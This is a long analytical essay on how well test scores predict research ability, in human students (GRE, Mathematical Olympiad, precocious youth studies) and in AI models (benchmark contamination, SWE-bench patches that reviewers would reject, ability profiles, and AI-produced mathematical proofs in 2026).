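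Another Vanderbilt program came close to the ideal experiment because it did not use the GRE to decide whom to admit. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) studied its students, whose scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile, and again found no association with success. Range restriction cannot explain this result. But the sample was only 28 students, according to *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences*, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.35 would not be significant.

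Undergraduate grades may be no better than test scores at predicting success. *Undergraduate GPA does not predict success in PhD programs* reports no link for master's students from two universities that mainly serve minorities.

### The dispute over physics admissions

Larger samples have not settled the question either, partly because researchers disagree about how to analyse them. *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2019) used records on 3,962 students in 24 American physics programs to estimate how each admissions criterion is related to the odds of finishing the doctorate when the others stay fixed. Undergraduate grades were statistically significant in all four versions of the analysis, the quantitative GRE in two, and the physics GRE in none. Among American students, those at the 90th percentile on the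 physics test were only 7 percentage points more likely to finish than those at the 10th.

The physicist Michael Weissman objected in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) that Miller and colleagues' analysis contained elementary statistical errors. They had compared students within groups of similarly ranked programs. A student with a low score at a top program probably had some other strength, so comparisons within such a group can hide part of what scores predict. Scores on the quantitative and physics tests also have a correlation of 0.55, so when an analysis includes both, neither may seem to matter much by itself, although the two together are informative. Failing to find a statistically significant effect also doesn't show that there is none.

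*Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access"* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis without the rankings or the other criteria and got nearly the same result. Each percentile point on the physics test added 0.0058 (standard error 0.0031) to the log odds of finishing, so 80 points multiply the odds by e^(80 × 0.0058), or about 1.6. The 95% confidence interval for that multiplier runs from slightly below 1 (no benefit) to 2.6, so the data are compatible with the test being anything from useless to rather useful.

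Each side is partly right about range restriction. Scores on the physics test varied almost as much among the enrolled students as among all physicists who took it. On the quantitative test, the middle half of enrolled students spanned 10 percentile points, compared with 22 for all physicists who took it, a ratio close to the *u* of 2 in the worked example. *Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions approaches in physics"* (2023) continues the argument for Weissman's side, citing a reanalysis in which the two tests together made a substantial difference among students with equal undergraduate grades.

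Finishing a doctorate is a poor measure of research ability. Miller and colleagues note that most students who leave do so for reasons such as an unwelcoming department or a conflict with a supervisor, and no physics test could predict those. This may also be why *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, a study of 1,805 students, gave the GRE "a low mark".

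### Olympiads and precocious children

Scores in competition mathematics predict later research much more clearly. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, high-school students from around the world try to solve six new problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) tracked the later doctorates, publications and prizes of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A difference of ten points, a little less than one standard deviation, therefore corresponded to a 10 percentage point difference in the chance of a doctorate, compared with an average chance of 22% among all participants. Points on the hardest problems were the most predictive.

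All of these people had already won places on their national teams, so their narrow range of ability should have weakened the link. It remained visible, probably because the Olympiad is hard enough to separate the very best. The average score was 16 out of 42, whereas nearly all physics students score close to perfect on the quantitative GRE.

Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, as graduates of the ten leading departments. But only about ten of the 4,710 participants won one. This result is consistent with the fact that most top adult performers were not top performers when young, because an outcome can be fifty times as likely for one group and still be rare.

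The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He gave the SAT, a college-entrance test for students of about 17, to children of 12 and 13. In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 participants, all in the top 1% of their age group in mathematics, more than 25 years after they took the test. Those who had scored higher as children were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, even among people with the same level of degree. This counts against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. But only 4.1% of the 1,650 participants in a 2014 report had tenure at a major research university.

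High scores may also contribute to success, since they bring confidence, scholarships and places at good universities. Neither study can fully separate this effect from that of talent. In a newer study, *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang conclude that Olympiads can be powerful tools for identifying future innovators early. That can be true whether high scores help cause later success or only reflect talent.

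### Why a score can forecast research at all

Olympiad problems resemble research only slightly. As Agarwal and Gaule point out, contestants know that a solution exists, have very little time, and may not consult books or colleagues. Research mathematicians must also invent concepts and decide what might be true. According to *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*, Goro Shimura, a leading number theorist, found such problems artificial and thought that serious young mathematicians would lose nothing by ignoring the contest. If contest scores still predict success in research, they must reflect traits that the contest does not measure directly.

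General reasoning is the best supported of these traits. Kuncel and colleagues argue that people who reason well learn their field faster, and that this knowledge then improves their work. That would explain why subject tests, which measure the knowledge itself, predict better than the general test. Curiosity probably plays a part too, because a 21-year-old who knows a lot of physics has usually enjoyed it for years.

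It is more doubtful that test scores predict persistence. Kuncel and colleagues argue that the GRE captures few differences in motivation because it measures what people can do when they try their hardest for a few hours. They expected scores to correlate only weakly with the number of papers someone publishes, since publishing takes interest in research and persistence with journals. The North Carolina results fit this, because a former supervisor has seen whether a student keeps going after an experiment fails.

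A score also relies on abilities that examiners take for granted, which people share because they all have human brains and many years of schooling. But even among people, the same score can mean different things when backgrounds differ. Olympiad participants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% less than participants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Weaker universities and the need to earn money are likely reasons. Agarwal and Gaule also consider that some of these participants may have trained harder for the contest, in which case their scores would overstate their ability.

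A score is most informative when nobody has had much chance to practise for the test. The organisers of the Olympiad set new problems every year. Many of the children who took the SAT at 12 had not yet been taught the mathematics in it, so those who did well must have worked a lot of it out for themselves.

Simple arithmetic shows how much practice can matter. Suppose a score is the sum of general ability and practice on similar questions, that the two are unrelated, and that only ability helps with research. The correlation between score and ability is then

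σ_A / √(σ_A² + σ_P²)

where σ_A is the spread in ability and σ_P is the spread in the points gained from practice. If practice varies a third as much as ability, the correlation is 0.95. If it varies three times as much, the correlation is 0.32. With a correlation of 0.4 between ability and later research, the score would predict research at 0.38 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. Real practice also builds some useful skill, so the true loss would be smaller.

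When these conditions fail, as they may for a model, a score still shows how well the test-taker answers that kind of question, but the correlations found in humans no longer indicate much else. To find out what a model's score predicts, researchers would have to compare the scores of many models with the research those models produce. A model might do better or worse at research than its score suggests. It might do better, for example, if it has read most of the literature in a field, an advantage no student with the same score has.

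The argument also has a gap that better data on students would not close. All of these studies compared different people and found that those with higher scores did somewhat better later. None raised a person's score and then checked whether that person's research improved. A student who gains 50 points from a month of practice tests is probably about as good a researcher as before. The forecast for models, however, starts from scores that rise with training, and it holds only if whatever raises the scores also improves the models' research.

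## What benchmark scores predict about models

A model's benchmark score can rise without the model getting better at research. Its training data may contain the test questions, its developers may have trained it on tasks based on the test, or the scoring program may accept work that an expert would reject. Students can also memorize past papers or fool a careless marker, but a model has far more opportunity to do so. Scores still carry some information about models, and researchers have begun to use them to forecast results on unfamiliar tasks.

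### Test questions in the training data

AI researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes the questions or answers of a test. This often happens by accident, because people post test questions on the web, where developers collect training text. A single copy may do little harm, because a model has to see a fact many times to learn it, but a popular benchmark can appear on many pages.

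One way to measure contamination is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar precaution. Because the model might have learned about past software flaws in training, OpenAI also tested its hacking ability on new material, including a set dated June to August 2026.

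Another approach is to keep the questions secret, as Epoch AI does with its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the most difficult part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% that September.

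Contamination probably doesn't explain such a steep rise, although OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight problems over two runs, five of them withheld. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. The numbers are small, but contamination would have produced a higher rate on the problems OpenAI had. GPT-6 Astra's score is stronger evidence against contamination, since a model that misses only about one problem must have solved nearly all the withheld ones.

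The scores from 2025 and late 2026 are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score went up while the rankings stayed similar. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. The best model of July 2025 had solved two or three Tier 4 problems. Even if it could also have solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved at most 15 of the remaining 43, or 35%. Most of the rise is therefore real improvement, and models have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

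### Practising for the test

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without having any of the benchmark's questions, by training the model on tasks with the same format and the same kind of scoring. Sutskever suspected that developers were taking ideas for training tasks from benchmarks, but this is hard to measure because companies rarely publish what they train on.

AstaBench is a benchmark of scientific research tasks from the research institute Ai2. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that the company General Reasoning has turned one of these tasks, SUPER-Expert, into a practice environment for reinforcement learning. A model trained there may get better both at working with research code and at handling the peculiarities of SUPER-Expert, and its later score on the task would not show how much of the gain came from each.

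A score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test, often called a harness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the puzzles on which Kannegieter compared models with people. Buntz (2026) reported in *R&D World* that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Only the lower score allows a fair comparison with other models, though a developer who plans to build a custom harness may care more about the higher one.

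### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch, or change to the code, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code would also read the patch before merging it into the project.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

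The maintainers turned down nearly a third of the patches that earlier reviewers had accepted, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

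Some of the rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem. The gap seemed to widen by almost ten points a year, but this trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had led the field at release.

The comparison was harder on the models than ordinary work would be, because each model had only one attempt. A programmer whose patch is rejected gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, so it does not treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The comparison also included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. But the result shows that a model that scores 60% on this benchmark cannot necessarily resolve 60% of a project's problems unaided.

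Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests for one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR also looked for this error and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the 27 problems it checked. On SWE-bench Verified, at least, accepting bad work seems to be the bigger problem.

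### Questions from real research projects

Most science benchmarks consist of questions that have little to do with any particular piece of research. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that researchers would have to answer in their work. Specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics broke projects that interested them into 43 recurring tasks, called scenarios. They then collected or wrote 1,125 questions, and kept a question only if a panel agreed that it was valid and had the correct answer.

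GPT-5 had scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions. On the new questions, at its highest reasoning setting, it scored 0.75 in materials science, 0.69 in biology and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. Its scores on individual tasks varied much more. It scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones, but 0.23 on reading NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance) spectra, which chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. Few chemists would be so good at the first task and so bad at the second, because a chemistry degree teaches both.

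This unevenness is more informative than the lower averages. A harder test produces lower scores, and some of the tasks, such as inferring a metal atom's oxidation state from the molecule's structure alone, are practically impossible for human experts without software. A score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 is worse than a working chemist.

Newer and more expensive models improved less on these tasks than they had on mathematics and programming tests. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and clearly lower on eight of the tasks. Giving it more time to reason raised its chemistry score from 0.53 to 0.60 but made almost no difference elsewhere. Training a model to reason did help. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 1.00 on judging whether a molecule meets a common rule of thumb for oral drugs, while a similar model without this training scored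 0.65.

Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same questions. In chemistry and physics, the scores of the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek were correlated above 0.8 across tasks. On four of 22 questions about making porous materials called metal-organic frameworks, all four models made the same mistake. If each model got 30% of the questions wrong and their errors were unrelated, all four would miss a given question less than 1% of the time.

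Some overlap in errors is normal, because hard questions are hard for everybody. But Song and colleagues think similar training data is a likely cause. If so, a majority vote among several models will often fail to catch a mistake. A test score for one of these models also adds less to what we know about the others than another student's score would.

### When the parts do not predict the whole

Song and colleagues also gave models eight research projects. In each one, a model proposed candidates, such as molecules or equations, and a simulation or another program evaluated them. The model then used the results to propose better candidates. For some of these projects, the table compares the best models' performance on related questions with their performance on the project itself.

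| Project | Related questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing proteins, editing genes, improving organic molecules, finding equations that fit data | Good | Good |
| Solving a physics model of many interacting magnets | Poor | Most models did no better than a simple evolutionary search |
| Finding metal compounds with a desired electrical property | Poor | Three models found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 suggestions |
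| Planning complete routes for making molecules | Good | No better than traditional software |

Scores on the questions predicted the outcomes of the first two projects in the table correctly and the other two incorrectly. In the search for metal compounds, the models could not reliably predict basic properties such as oxidation states. But they received a result after every round, so they could do well by identifying which changes helped, even with little information about why. A model with a low score may therefore still be useful if something can check its suggestions quickly.

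The models made mistakes in planning a synthesis for almost the opposite reason. They handled individual reactions well, but a route has several steps, and one invalid molecule makes the whole route invalid. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, did best because it wrote fewer invalid molecules. Anyone choosing a model by its score on single reactions would have picked one that was worse at planning.

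Song and colleagues tried only one search method, and eight projects are too few to estimate how often this happens. Each project came with a program that scored the candidates, so the models did not have to decide what was worth looking for. Song and colleagues compare success on ordinary science tests to straight A's in coursework, which do not make someone a great researcher. But human students who get good grades in one part of chemistry are usually reasonably competent in the rest.

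Their newest models date from 2025, but more recent ones also score lower when the questions become more realistic. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) revised an earlier benchmark of practical biology so that models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and often had to find the right paper or data file first. Their accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the old version.

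Removing the answer options explains part of this drop. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 70%, so it loses ten points without the options. The rest of the drop must come from the harder questions and from having to find and read the sources, which a biologist does every day.

### What scores on different benchmarks have in common

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which suggests that scores reflect more than contamination, practice and lenient marking. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three underlying factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, accounted for most of the differences. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation among publicly available models.

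Psychologists found a similar common factor in human test scores more than a century ago, and it is one reason a short exam can predict so much about a person. The common factor may have a simpler explanation in models. A model with more weights and more training data is better at almost everything, so any collection of small and large models will show a strong one. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among pupils aged 5 to 18 because both increase with age.

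The common factor is therefore useful for comparing an old, small model with a new, large one, but much less useful for deciding whether the best current model could do research, because that model already scores high on nearly everything. The factors also depend on which models the researchers include. Zhou and colleagues observe in a 2025 preprint that the factors changed within a few months as new models came out.

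### Forecasting results from an ability profile

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a method that does not depend on comparing models with each other. The method builds an ability profile of 18 numbers for each model. The University of Cambridge led the study, and its partners included ETS, which makes the GRE.

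A set of written rules defines 18 kinds of demand that a question can make and describes each level, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven of these are general abilities, such as logical reasoning or knowing what one doesn't know, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. Ten easy additions, for instance, take more work than one but no better arithmetic. GPT-4o applied the rules to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

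The model being tested then answers all the questions. For each kind of demand, the researchers select the questions in which no other demand is higher, and work out how often the model succeeds at each level. They fit a curve to these success rates, which in its basic form is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*d* − *a*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *d* is the level of demand, and *s* is how steeply the chance of success falls as demand rises. The model's ability, *a*, is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, the largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3. If *s* were 1, this model would answer about 79% of questions correctly at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

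A model's average score falls when someone adds harder questions to the test, but its ability should stay about the same. Distinguishing the two helps settle some disputes over whether models can reason. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder part of an Olympiad benchmark, although all three supposedly test reasoning. GSM8K requires little reasoning, while the Olympiad problems require a great deal. GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, which lowers the score of a small model that reasons well.

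Each of the 20 benchmarks either failed to measure what its makers intended or also measured something else. A test of medical calculation depended largely on finding the relevant details in a long text. Zhou and colleagues attribute near-perfect scores on SAT questions, such as GPT-4o's 98.3%, partly to contamination, since such questions are common online.

For each model, the researchers train a small statistical program to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly, based on the question's demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess. They test the program on pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and count how often the program gave the first a higher chance. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, as would using the model's average score, which is the same for every question. The program was right 84% of the time on familiar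 kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks.

So results on one set of questions help predict results on quite different ones. But Zhou and colleagues predict which questions a given model will answer correctly, whereas universities use the GRE to predict which of two people will do better. Their questions are also all in text and have short solutions compared with a research project. The most accurate of their 15 models was OpenAI's o1, and the battery had few questions at the highest level, so it would be less informative about the best models of late 2026. The battery also has no scale for persistence or for judging which problems deserve a year's work.

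### Testing research tasks directly

If ordinary test scores are a doubtful guide to research ability, researchers can test models on research tasks instead. AstaBench has more than 2,400 problems in reading scientific literature, writing code, analysing data and carrying out a complete small project. When Ai2 published the first results in August 2025, the best system scored about 53%. When Ai2 tested newer models in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 58.0%.

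The overall score doesn't show how performance on separate skills or steps differs from performance on complete projects. GPT-5.5 was the best of the new models at coding and data analysis and slightly ahead at understanding literature, but Claude Opus 4.7 was better at complete projects. Another Claude model graded the projects, which may have raised its score. In the 2025 results, the best system fully completed only 3% of the hardest projects, though it often got 60 to 70% of the steps right.

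Ordinary errors could explain the result, because they accumulate across the steps as they do in other combined tasks. A model that gets each of eight steps right 65% of the time will complete all eight only about 3% of the time. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that models lack some special ability to put the steps together.

Other tasks test the care that a supervisor expects of a beginner. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces AARRI-Bench, in which "RRI" stands for "real research intern". Researchers ranging from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students wrote its 82 tasks, which they thought people would find easy but a model would probably fail. The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.7 with a simple harness, succeeded at 68.3% of the tasks. The same model succeeded at 64.6% and 62.2% with two more elaborate harnesses,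 but these differences amount to only a few tasks and could easily be due to chance.

In one task, the model had to review a manuscript with made-up data. The final decimal digits of all the results were identical, which a human reader would probably notice. Only Claude Opus 4.7 with the Claude Code harness noticed it. The other combinations of model and harness, including the one with the best overall score, criticised smaller problems instead. In another task, the model had to avoid ideas its supervisor had already rejected. Claude Opus 4.7 with a different harness proposed one of them twice in different words.

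These failures are closer to what a recommendation letter covers than to what the GRE measures. But Wang and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected models to fail, so 68.3% probably understates how well a model would do on an intern's ordinary work. Nearly all the tasks also took a model less than ten minutes, which is too short to show whether it would notice after several weeks that a project was making no progress.

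## What models have done when given research

By the end of 2026, models had worked for hours or days on research questions whose answers were unknown or not yet published. The results include proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and two papers that reviewers firmly rejected.

Research can be divided into choosing a question, choosing an approach, carrying it out, and judging whether the result answers the question. A failed experiment can send the researcher back to the approach or even to the question. Students often start by carrying out a supervisor's plan and only later choose their own questions. A model may be far better at some of these parts than others, and people may do some of them for it.

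### From one conjecture to 372 problems

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that if you place *n* points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the counterexample came from a general-purpose model, which OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

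People had to do some work before a model could attempt Erdős's problems. Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, so Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for a public list (Quanta Magazine, 2026). On Bloom's list, 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of these had been solved years earlier without his knowing. eWeek reports that OpenAI faced a backlash in October 2025 after its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. The model had mostly found solutions that were already in print.

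By the summer of 2026, an early version of OpenAI's model Astra had found new results on ten problems, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents these results. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

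On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or one for every 17 problems the model attempted.

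Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a result cost $100 to $1,000 on average. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. A year of a doctoral student's work costs more than that, and the student may not solve a well-known open problem. But a student also learns from the attempt, whereas the model's weights stay the same.

Less than a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. By 10 October it had repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. These are small numbers for 722 manuscripts, but four days is too short for people to have read most of them. Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean proof for 42% of the results, while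 Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the proportion at about a third. A Lean proof rules out mistakes in the argument, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. On 10 October, nobody had done this for the whole release.

### The largest results of the autumn

On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a day later OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the proof. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space it takes to turn a needle, which human mathematicians settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

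Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many prime numbers lie below a number *x*. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the error in this estimate is roughly √*x* at most. One of the October manuscripts had already proved a weaker limit, roughly *x*^(7/8). There are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, and the estimate of that count could be off by roughly 100 trillion under the October result, compared with roughly 100 million under the Riemann hypothesis.

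On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid. No one has produced a version that a person could read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages.

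Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which settle a problem from the late 1970s about the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. Both are computed by multiplying entries of the table and combining the products. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. There are fast methods for the determinant, but the new theorem shows that no method can compute the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of the table's size. Both proofs come with Lean versions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result, for now, the most important of the year in his field.

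### Counting famous problems

A list of successes chosen by the companies that achieved them can't show how fast mathematics as a whole is moving. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) considered counting solutions to problems on existing lists, such as the Millennium Prize problems and the mathematician Ben Green's 100 open problems. It concluded that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated, but this was hard to measure. In some areas the number of new papers had doubled in less than a year, but that number is a poor measure of their value.

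djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the best single year had four. At most 31 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, while 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year.

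Ranking problems by mentions keeps companies from deciding which ones count, but it measures fame, which only partly reflects importance. A problem also needs a name and an agreed statement to be mentioned often, and such problems are the easiest to give to a model. A vague but important question, such as what the right definition of an object should be, would rarely get onto the list. The count also includes solutions by people who had a lot of help from AI.

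The unit distance result was a counterexample, but two counts of AI results don't support the idea that models succeed mainly by searching for odd cases that people had missed. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 results in the October release, or 21%, were counterexamples.

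### Who chose the questions and the approaches

People had posed all of these problems, some long before computers existed. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes how little else a person now has to do: find an open problem that a respected mathematician thought worth publishing, paste the statement into a model, add a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two. OpenAI's method was apparently not much more elaborate. According to the company, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt. (An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, often with tools.) But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot see how much guidance the other prompts contained.

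A group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release by saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that many people mocked this statement. In one sense it is plainly wrong, because mathematicians publish open problems hoping somebody will solve them. Posing these problems already takes considerable work, since whoever writes down a conjecture has judged that it is probably true, that it isn't trivial, and that other results would follow from it.

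The models did choose approaches, sometimes very well. One October manuscript concerns whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. An obvious way to extend that result was to describe the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain type of formula, but nobody had found one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof does not need such a description. The model therefore chose a way around an obstacle on which others had been stuck for decades.

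More often, it seems, the models combined methods that people had developed separately. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favorite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in the solutions to two unrelated October problems and called those solutions "deeply creative". Someone who knew Sauer's papers and both problems might have seen the connection, but few people read that widely, so the models have an advantage that a student's education doesn't provide.

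Alpöge and Claude both shaped the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge, who had been interested in the problem since he was a student, guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His account leaves open whether Claude could have found the approach without him, but it is a reason not to credit the result only to the model.

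### Record curves and new proteins

Sometimes people give the model an approach as well as a question. An elliptic curve is an equation like *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number. Mathematicians do not know whether the rank has an upper limit. Epoch AI includes the search for curves of large rank in a collection of open problems whose answers a program can check.

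Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). Three new records in a few months is fast progress, but it extends a human method. It also leaves open whether there is a largest rank, since finding more record curves cannot prove that there is none.

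In biology, laboratory experiments can test a model's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models designed proteins to bind to five targets, a task for which biologists usually rely on specialised models. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and select candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs of GPT-6.2 showed signs of binding to all five targets.

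About 11% of the protein designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). A laboratory that tests twenty designs at that rate has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, so 11% can be enough in protein design, though it would be a terrible mark on a student's exam. Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug. People had decided beforehand to test for binding, and the laboratory determined which proteins bound.

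### Two questions without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of research that people still did in these cases. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade what the agent wrote. The agent could not have seen the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question. Ordinary conference reviewers are much less reliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

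The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how well one can control them. The second, from the University of Toronto, was about designing a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector should warn when new data differ from the data the model was built for. The authors wrote the agent's questions without hinting at promising approaches.

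The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for running experiments, and access to the web. It could start copies of itself as assistants and send its drafts to several AI reviewers. The researchers then graded the two papers as they would conference submissions.

| Criterion | Personas | Detector |
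|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
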